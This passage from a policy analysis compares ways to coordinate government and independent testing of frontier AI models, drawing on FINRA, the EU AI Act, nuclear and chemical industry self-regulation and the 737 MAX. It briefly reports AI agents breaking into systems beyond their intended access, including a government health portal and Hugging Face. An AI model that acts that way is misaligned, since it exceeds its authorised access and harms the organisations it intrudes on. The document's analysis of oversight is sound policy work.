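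By 4 December 2026 the companies had not announced the authority's launch. The separate White House accord may move faster. Its signatories promised external auditors, who are due by 31 December, and CNA gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for the signatories' internal controls. If the authority opens early in 2027, the three companies behind it will have chosen their auditors before it can say who is qualified.

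### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The companies' reported model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It also inspects the firms and sets the exams that many of their staff must pass. American law gives it powers that an ordinary trade association does not have.

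FINRA membership is compulsory in practice, because the Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to general brokers. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't just leave and keep trading. Under the reported AI plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would join voluntarily, and any of them could presumably leave.

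FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel firms and bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion can close a brokerage. The AI authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. Its members could agree by contract to let it fine them, but a developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Expulsion would bring only bad publicity unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

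The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can review and overturn its disciplinary decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, although some of their representatives hope for a relationship with the government later.

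The plan therefore has none of the three so far. It would share FINRA's industry funding and standard-setting role, the features most likely to worry critics such as Gomez. Government supervision of FINRA protects smaller brokers as well as customers, because a group of large firms cannot change the rules on its own. Without such supervision, a developer that thought the authority's threshold unfair would have to complain to the authority itself or go to court.

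The number of members matters too. If 3,000 brokers paid equal fees, losing one would cost FINRA about 0.03% of its fee income. If three developers funded the AI authority equally, one could remove a third of its budget by leaving. The authority's staff would know this when they wrote up a bad result for one of the three.

Even FINRA's full powers do not guarantee good inspections. In 2009 a special committee of its board reported that staff had missed chances to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's huge fraud, despite earlier warnings. FINRA is also an imperfect model for testing AI, since it mainly supervises firms and their conduct and does not test every financial product before a broker sells it. The AI authority would need technical staff of a kind FINRA has never had to employ.

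### A government body as lead

A government office does not depend on developers' fees, and it can bring in defence and intelligence specialists whom a consortium could not hire. It can also get many developers to take part voluntarily. In May 2026 the American institute announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. It then had agreements with five developers, compared with the three reportedly planning the Standards Authority.

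Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that this arrangement is still too close to industry. She cites the institute's voluntary agreements, its role as point of contact, and its focus on national security, which leaves out harms such as the misuse of personal data. She had similar doubts about a proposed White House working group of officials and executives, because the companies under review would help design the review. A government lead can therefore face pressure from politicians and industry at once, and the American institute's recent troubles show that the political risk is real.

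Legal authority can give a government a reach that no consortium has. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would use financial penalties to enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into a government health-statistics portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

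Under the Australian plan, a new regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The regulator could then start work without first recruiting its own testers. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluations of their models. But the government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which models are covered, so it is too early to count Australia as proof that the arrangement works.

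### An independent organisation as lead

The lead could be an organisation independent of both developers and government. METR, for example, has the expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before release, and it publishes its findings. But it receives computing credits from the developers it works with, and Hatheway notes that developers often deny full access to evaluators they have no relationship with.

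She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropy. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. This would help increase the supply of evaluators, but somebody would still have to coordinate the institutes.

If METR or one of these institutes became the lead, it would coordinate evaluators it competes with for access and staff. It might schedule its own tests first or judge a rival's unfamiliar method harshly, perhaps without meaning to. A separate non-profit that ran no tests would avoid this conflict, but it would need enough technical staff to understand the evaluators' work and would have to persuade developers to cooperate without being able to offer them a test.

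### Comparing the candidates

| | One of the developers | Developers' consortium | Independent organisation | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, especially on its own models | High if members lend staff | High at the best evaluators, which are small | Depends on budget; can add intelligence and defence specialists |
| Access | Rivals are likely to refuse | Members can agree to it by contract | By invitation | By invitation, unless the law compels it |
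| Independence | Very low | Low while members pay and control the board | Fairly high, but developers control access | Usually high from industry, lower from politicians |
| Speed | Slow, because rivals must first accept it | Fairly quick with a few like-minded members | Quick for one test, slower across many developers | Quick under voluntary agreements, slow if it needs a new law |
| Reach over non-members | Only models already on sale or open to download | The same | The same | Every developer in its market, if the law says so |
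| Exposure to capture | Controlled by one company from the start | High, from its largest members | Moderate, from funders and developers that grant access | From politicians, and from industry if it relies on goodwill |

These ratings are judgements about typical cases, and a particular body could do better or worse. A consortium with an outside majority on its board would be more independent than its rating in the table, and a government institute whose director the president can dismiss at will would be less independent than its rating.

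A developer would be the weakest candidate for lead. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, competitors can let one company file joint paperwork because the law already requires the data and a public agency checks it. In most countries, neither condition holds for frontier AI developers, and an unreleased model is much more sensitive than a toxicity study.

The choice among the remaining options depends on what the lead will do. A consortium can handle access agreements, schedules and report formats, because developers will soon complain about mistakes in them. A body that developers don't control should list the risks and collect the results. A developer may benefit, at least for a while, if a risk is left off the list or a bad result is withheld, and a consortium has little reason to correct either omission.

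For those functions, a government body is the better choice if it has competent staff and some protection from political interference, because only a government body can gain authority over every developer in its market. Otherwise, a separate non-profit would be safer. Giving developers seats on its board would help build trust, but they should not have a majority. FINRA's board, for example, has more public members than industry members.

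## Choosing between voluntary commitments and legal duties

The EU AI Office can legally require developers to provide a model, while the British and American institutes can only ask. A government designating a lead coordinator therefore has to decide how much to leave to developers' voluntary commitments. Other industries have used both approaches for decades, with good and bad results from each.

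### Four points on which arrangements differ

Four questions are useful for comparing testing arrangements: whether a developer must submit to testing, whether the lead can inspect for itself, what happens if a developer refuses, and whether a member can leave. The words "voluntary" and "compulsory" are too broad to be much use here. FINRA, for example, is private but compulsory in practice.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March, and in February the lead wants to test whether the model can break into company networks. If the developer has no duty to submit to testing, it can say it is too busy. If it has to submit but the lead cannot inspect the model, it can send a summary of its own tests. If it refuses without penalty, the other developers will notice. And if it can resign from the scheme on 28 February, even a large fine for members will do little to deter it.

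A scheme can be strict on three of these points and still fail on the fourth.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each of the six companies promised in the accord of 29 September 2026. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of that last kind.

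The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That task is narrow enough that an auditor could confirm that a developer's monitoring works without testing whether the model can attack a network.

No developer has a legal duty to submit to any of this. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. The document also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. None of the four layers lets one signatory examine another's models or read its audit, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other",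 as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In practice, each company will police itself with an auditor it has chosen, which creates other risks.

Trump also called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive their customers, may be able to enforce it indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could punish companies that break their promises because they made them in public. If a developer announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them, the FTC would have a specific falsehood to prove.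 It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word. Even a successful case would punish only the false claim, and would not necessarily give an evaluator access to the model.

Lawsuits are another possible consequence. Duball notes that OpenAI already faces a class action over the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The Cato Institute thinks audits would help courts tell a reckless developer from an unlucky one. That gives careful companies a reason to want a thorough audit, though careless ones may not want their weaknesses recorded.

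The accord has no exit terms, so a company could leave by no longer doing what it promised. Companies could do something similar under the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from them from July 2023, which included internal and external security testing of AI. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 signatories FedScoop had asked explicitly said they would keep their promises. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. That did not mean they had abandoned their commitments, but outsiders could not tell which promises still held.

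Those earlier promises may have done some good. FedScoop cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity, but found that public reporting of what the models could do needed more work. It also cautions that the companies might have done the same work without a pledge.

### The December milestones

On 3 December the six companies and the White House task force set deadlines for the accord. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each should also announce by that date a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, a weaker commitment than the others.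 The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that they must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, but CNA's list does not include these.

Under the accord, each company designates its own committee, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* correctly reports. If all six companies comply, there will be six committees, each reviewing one company. Some coverage gives the impression that one committee will review them all. Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*, a summary of another outlet's report, incorrectly refers to "an independent committee of their boards" and incorrectly says the measures are "mandated". The first mistake may have come from the White House's wording, which is less clear than the accord's and says "the companies" aim to convene an independent committee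 of "its board".

Each company also sets its own minimum standards. One company could require an alert within an hour when an AI agent contacts an unknown computer, while another could require staff to review the agent's activity once a week. Both would have a minimum standard by 31 January, and both committees could truthfully report compliance. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but have not said who will organise the meetings or settle disagreements.

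The White House task force is the closest the signatories have to a coordinator. Trump created it to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the accord, but it has since brought the companies together and agreed on a timetable with them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

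A timetable does make failure easier to see, since a reporter can ask each company in January to name its auditor. But the published milestones do not require the companies to send their audits to the task force, so it could not compare them as a lead would. Even the task force's present role may end soon. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board committees are due to meet.

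### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

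Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to test its models and be able to prove it, but it doesn't have to give every model to the EU AI Office for testing before release. The Commission can demand documents and, if these don't settle whether the developer has complied, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

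The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Suppose that refusing a test lets this developer release a model four weeks earlier, and that each week is worth €100 million. It gains €400 million, so a certain fine of €600 million would deter it. If it sees only a 50% chance of paying it, the expected fine is €300 million, and refusing is profitable. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and many developers would worry more about losing the European market than about the fine.

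Developers cannot opt out of the Act, but they can keep a model out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that handled both images and text, citing regulatory uncertainty. The Act may also have limited reach over models used only internally, like the unreleased one involved in OpenAI's July break-in.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, accompanies the Act. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer may do without them if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. After release, the developer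 should give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models similar to safe ones.

These terms are more specific than anything in the White House accord, although the exceptions leave room for argument. For example, if a developer advertises for an evaluator in August, gets no suitable reply and releases its model in September, the AI Office has to decide whether the developer searched early enough.

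OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it does. A signatory that left the Code would be in the same position, so leaving would add work without removing the duty to comply.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appears to have announced no fines under these rules by early December 2026. It does not have to publish every request for documents or access, so it may have taken steps that are not public. A fine within four months would also be very fast. Under the Digital Services Act, another European law, the Commission opened a case against the social network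 X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. For now, there is much better evidence about what the AI Act allows than about how well it works.

### The nuclear industry's inspections of itself

The best case for industry schemes comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and raise standards. Every American company operating a commercial nuclear plant joined.

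INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks watching people work, checking equipment and interviewing managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the other companies learn them, which puts chief executives whose plants do badly under pressure from their peers.

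A bad grade can also cost money. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The operators also have good reason to worry about one another's plants, because American law makes all of them contribute if a nuclear accident causes more damage than one plant's insurance covers. Each reactor's share can exceed $100 million.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and within months the company's chairman and president had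 both gone. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO. The episode suggests that colleagues' disapproval worked much better once the plant had lost its permission to operate.

In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by around 2000 it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for this improvement, but nobody can say how much. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

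Two layers of inspection did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years despite visits from both INPO and the NRC.

### Responsible Care and the companies that did less

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation everywhere. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on topics such as preventing pollution and accidents. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years they assessed their own progress, without outside inspectors.

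Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 American chemical facilities had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and line of business. A factory that released less than this counted as relatively clean. They could then compare members with non-members and follow both over time.

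Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, its members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without explicit penalties attracts companies that want the good name without doing the work.

Companies chose whether to join the voluntary programme, so differences between members and non-members could have another cause. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in a 2013 study of American plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but in a companion study they found that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. This is possibly because an accident badly harms the company itself, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. In voluntary testing, developers might likewise check more carefully for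 errors that annoy customers than for answers that help someone make biological weapons.

A fine can make honesty more profitable than cheating even when most cheats go undetected, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that belonging to a respected AI safety scheme is worth $10 million to a developer, and that doing the required work properly costs $8 million. An honest member gains $2 million. A member that does none of the work gains $10 million unless it is caught and expelled. If the chance of this is *p*, its expected gain in millions of dollars is 10 × (1 − *p*), so honesty is more profitable only if the scheme catches more than four cheats in five. If a regulator added a $30 million fine, the cheat's expected gain would fall to 10 − 40*p*, and honesty would be more profitable once the chance of detection passed one in five.

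### Boeing's 737 MAX

Legal authority did not prevent one of the worst recent failures of safety testing. An American aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner without Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval. The FAA can inspect the design, refuse to certify it and later ground the aircraft, and the manufacturer cannot opt out. This arrangement is about as strict as possible on all four points.

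But for decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to examine everything. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, while the FAA office overseeing them had around 45. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

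The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers later told the inspector general that they had not known about the change, and the FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

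In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed into the sea near Indonesia. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

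The Boeing employees who certified the company's aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress changed the law in 2020 to give the FAA more say over who does this work and to protect the employees who do it from interference by their managers.

Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became very safe, and an airliner might never have been finished if 45 officials had needed to oversee its entire design. The main failure was that Boeing could change a critical system without the right people at the FAA understanding the change. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's test of one version of a model and the developer then gave the model new tools.

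### What separates the successes from the failures

| Arrangement | Must a company submit? | Can anyone inspect? | What follows refusal? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Its chosen auditor | No set penalty | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, when the Commission demands access | The Commission and its experts | Fines, or removal from the market | Only by keeping the model out of the EU |
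| INPO | Yes, as a member | Staff from INPO and other operators | Pressure from other operators, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC | In theory, at the cost of its insurance |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to its own assessment | No outside inspector | Little in practice | Yes, by leaving the association |
| FAA certification | Yes | The FAA, which delegated much of the work | No certificate | No |

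INPO appears to have succeeded because outsiders inspected each plant, bad results had consequences, and leaving would have been very expensive. Responsible Care had none of these in its early years. The FAA had the power to impose all three, but it left much of the inspection to Boeing and kept too few people to supervise that work. A lead coordinator therefore needs legal or financial pressure behind it and enough skilled staff to notice when a developer's account is wrong.

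These are only three cases, and they are famous partly because they turned out so well or badly. INPO also had advantages that AI testing lacks. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer visiting another company's plant was not learning a competitor's secrets, as an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI's next model would be. The operators also shared the cost of any large accident, whereas Google does not have to pay when OpenAI's agents break into someone's computers.

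Responsible Care is the historical case most similar to the White House accord. The accord's outside auditors are an improvement on the chemical industry's early arrangements, provided developers let them see enough. But there is still no set penalty for refusal, and nobody collects the results. The accord's text leaves room for this to change, suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, a developer that does the minimum can cite the same White House announcement as the most careful developer.

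The EU's combination is more promising, at least as designed. The law requires evaluation and lets the Commission demand access, while the Code, which is easier to revise, contains the details. It could still fail as the FAA did if the AI Office has too few evaluators and has to accept whatever developers send. A government that cannot pass such a law soon should still take voluntary access, because evaluators can find flaws in the years before a law takes effect. It should record what access it gets and how often developers refuse, so that legislators can later see where a duty is needed.

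### Whether compulsion makes developers less candid

Some experts worry that legal powers would make testing worse. An evaluator depends on the developer's staff to explain how a model works, which tests gave odd results and which tools bring out its full ability. Engineers may share all this with a partner, but if the evaluator can get their company fined, they may send its questions to a lawyer who discloses only what the law requires. The British institute's tests of unreleased models show that voluntary cooperation can achieve a lot.

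Some evidence from aviation supports this objection. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report mistakes and near misses, promising limited protection from punishment. It soon realised that people would hesitate to report to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The programme has since received more than two million reports.

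But pilots still needed licences and the FAA could inspect aircraft. The reports came in despite this strict regulator because a separate body received them. An AI arrangement could copy this by letting the lead coordinate tests and hear developers' doubts while a regulator held the power to fine developers.

Voluntary arrangements do not guarantee candour either. OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government about the health-portal incident. A developer is likely to be more open about problems it can easily fix than about those that could stop a profitable release, which the evaluator most needs to know about.

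The law could require developers to provide a few things that an outsider can check: access to the model, notice of major changes to it, its test records, and prompt reports of serious incidents. It could protect anything else engineers tell the lead from being used to justify a fine, except in cases of deliberate concealment. An engineer could then help the next evaluator by saying "we think our biological test is too easy" without exposing the company to a penalty, though the company would still have to give access to the model.

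## Writing the mandate: who decides and who is only consulted

Whether developers take part by choice or by law, the lead needs a written mandate that sets out which questions it settles and which it leaves to others. The invented Model Testing Desk didn't have a proper mandate, so nobody was responsible for deciding what its two contradictory reports meant.

### Seven decisions to assign

A mandate for testing frontier models should name a decider for at least seven questions:

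- Which models does the scheme cover?
- How capable must a model be before it counts as dangerous?
- Which tasks, tools and number of attempts will the evaluators use?
- Who gets access to the model, to which version and for how long?
- What does the result mean?
- Who may see the result?
- Will the model come out on time, late or only for some customers?

The mandate should require the deciders to settle the threshold and the method before the test begins. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 45% of runs. It counts as dangerous under a 30% threshold and acceptable under a 60% one, so an official who picks the threshold after seeing the score in effect decides whether the model passes. An evaluator could do the same by changing the number of attempts.

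### Being told, being heard and being able to refuse

Other bodies will want a say in these decisions, and a mandate can determine how much they get. The weakest right is to be informed of an event or decision without having any formal say in it. For example, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious AI incident.

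A right to be consulted is stronger, although the decider can still go against the advice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives NIST this right over part of the American testing process.

Concurrence means the decider needs the other body's agreement. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary of State, who negotiates nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries, needs the Secretary of Energy's concurrence but only has to consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

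A veto lets a body block a decision that would otherwise go ahead. Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for filling wetlands, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can prohibit the use of a site. The EPA had used this power only 14 times in about 50 years by January 2023, when it restricted the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska.

A body can block a decision if the mandate requires its concurrence or gives it a veto, but its silence blocks the decision only in the first case. If four bodies must each concur, and each independently replies on time nine times in ten, all four reply on time only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A mandate designed for quick decisions should therefore use concurrence sparingly. Consultation with a deadline is faster, but the decider can ignore every comment unless the mandate also requires the decider to answer them.

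### Formal and real authority

The person whom the mandate names as decider may not decide in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions), which goes to whoever holds the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some projects would be disastrous, so a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. A boss who has studied the projects picks the best one. A boss who hasn't will approve the informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough for it to be better, on average, than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss keeps formal authority.

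The same reasoning applies to a lead and a developer. Let *E* be the chance that the lead finds out for itself how dangerous a model is, *e* the chance that the developer knows this, and α the chance that the developer's preferred decision is also best for the public. The lead follows the developer's advice when only the developer knows, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The lead therefore makes the best decision with probability *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

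Suppose *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The lead then follows the developer's advice 72% of the time, and the chance of the best decision is 56%. If the lead hires good testers and raises *E* to 0.6, it follows the developer's advice only 36% of the time, and the chance of the best decision rises to 78%.

Aghion and Tirole added that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to study the projects. If *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because the developer makes less effort, the better-staffed lead still reaches 0.70. But a lead that raised *E* only to 0.3 would end up at 0.475, worse than before it hired anyone. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a little supervision can be worse than almost none if it discourages the developer from testing.

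The default in AI testing also favours the developer, because it can usually release a model on schedule unless somebody objects. A lead coordinator that has learned nothing about the model has no grounds to object.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

An executive order instructs federal agencies on the president's behalf, so it can assign roles to officials without creating duties for companies. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing the United States has to a public mandate for testing frontier models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens the section with the officials who had to act within 60 days, by 1 August.

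The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security build the process. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the president's science and technology adviser.

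The order has no rule for settling a disagreement among the three builders, and published accounts differ on who leads. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the NSA as lead for the benchmark and the Treasury as lead for the developers' framework. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a single group led by the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* incorrectly includes NIST among the builders and omits the Treasury.

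Clause (a) requires the test's builders to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause does not cover biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War. This second list of consultees omits NIST and the Treasury, although the Treasury helps build the process.

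It is unclear whether the Director sets the threshold or decides which models meet it. The order's previous sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold, so grammatically the Director sets it, and Tom's Hardware reads the order that way. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), instead reads the order as having the departments set the threshold together and the Director apply it to each model.

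Cooley's reading fits the rest of the section better. Under the other reading, the section would have three departments and then the Director set the same threshold, and it would assign no one to designate models. If Cooley is right, the departments must consult NIST before they set the threshold, whereas the Director could set it alone without consulting NIST under the other reading.

Clause (b) tells the same officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Through it, developers would be able to:

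- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model, with protection for secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the clause. The period also ends when the model goes to the partners, which may be well before its public release. "Collaborate" is also vague, because it doesn't establish who decides if the developer wants a bank on the list and the government does not.

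Under clause (c), the section cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The section therefore leaves the release decision with the developer. But the order's general provisions preserve agencies' other legal powers, which turned out to matter a great deal. Another general provision prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a consultee whom the NSA ignored could not sue under the order.

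The order covers the earlier of the seven decisions better than the later ones. It assigns the method and the designation of models, and probably the threshold, though to whom is debatable. Access depends on the developer's consent. Nobody is assigned to explain what a result means for the public, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves decisions about publication to the people who ran the test.

### The case for splitting the NSA Director's job

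The law firm Ropes & Gray and the policy researchers who have examined clause (a) worry about the same official for different reasons. Ropes & Gray points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision on commercial products. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on a draft. A foreign developer may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

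The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The objection assumes that "such a determination" includes the threshold. Even on Cooley's reading, the NSA helps write the test and its Director applies it, so most of the objection still applies.

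The proposed remedy would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-government laboratories that work for federal agencies under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. The centres would carry out the assessments, but cleared federal agencies would still make the decisions, as they do when the government approves cloud services. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

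These centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and contains the NSA. They could still catch a faulty task or a scoring error, but would be less likely to catch a threshold that the department had set too high because it wanted a model quickly. A centre under another department might be a better choice for checking thresholds.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because a developer could train its model to pass published hacking tasks, and foreign governments might learn from them which attacks worry the NSA. De Mooy criticises the secrecy of the American framework but accepts that governments have good reason to review such models before release. She suggests copying export controls, which have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified.

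De Mooy's comparison is only partly apt, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but "30% success on the NSA's practice network" means little to a developer that has never seen the network. Her other suggestion, a public screen based on computing power or general capability, is easier to apply, and developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

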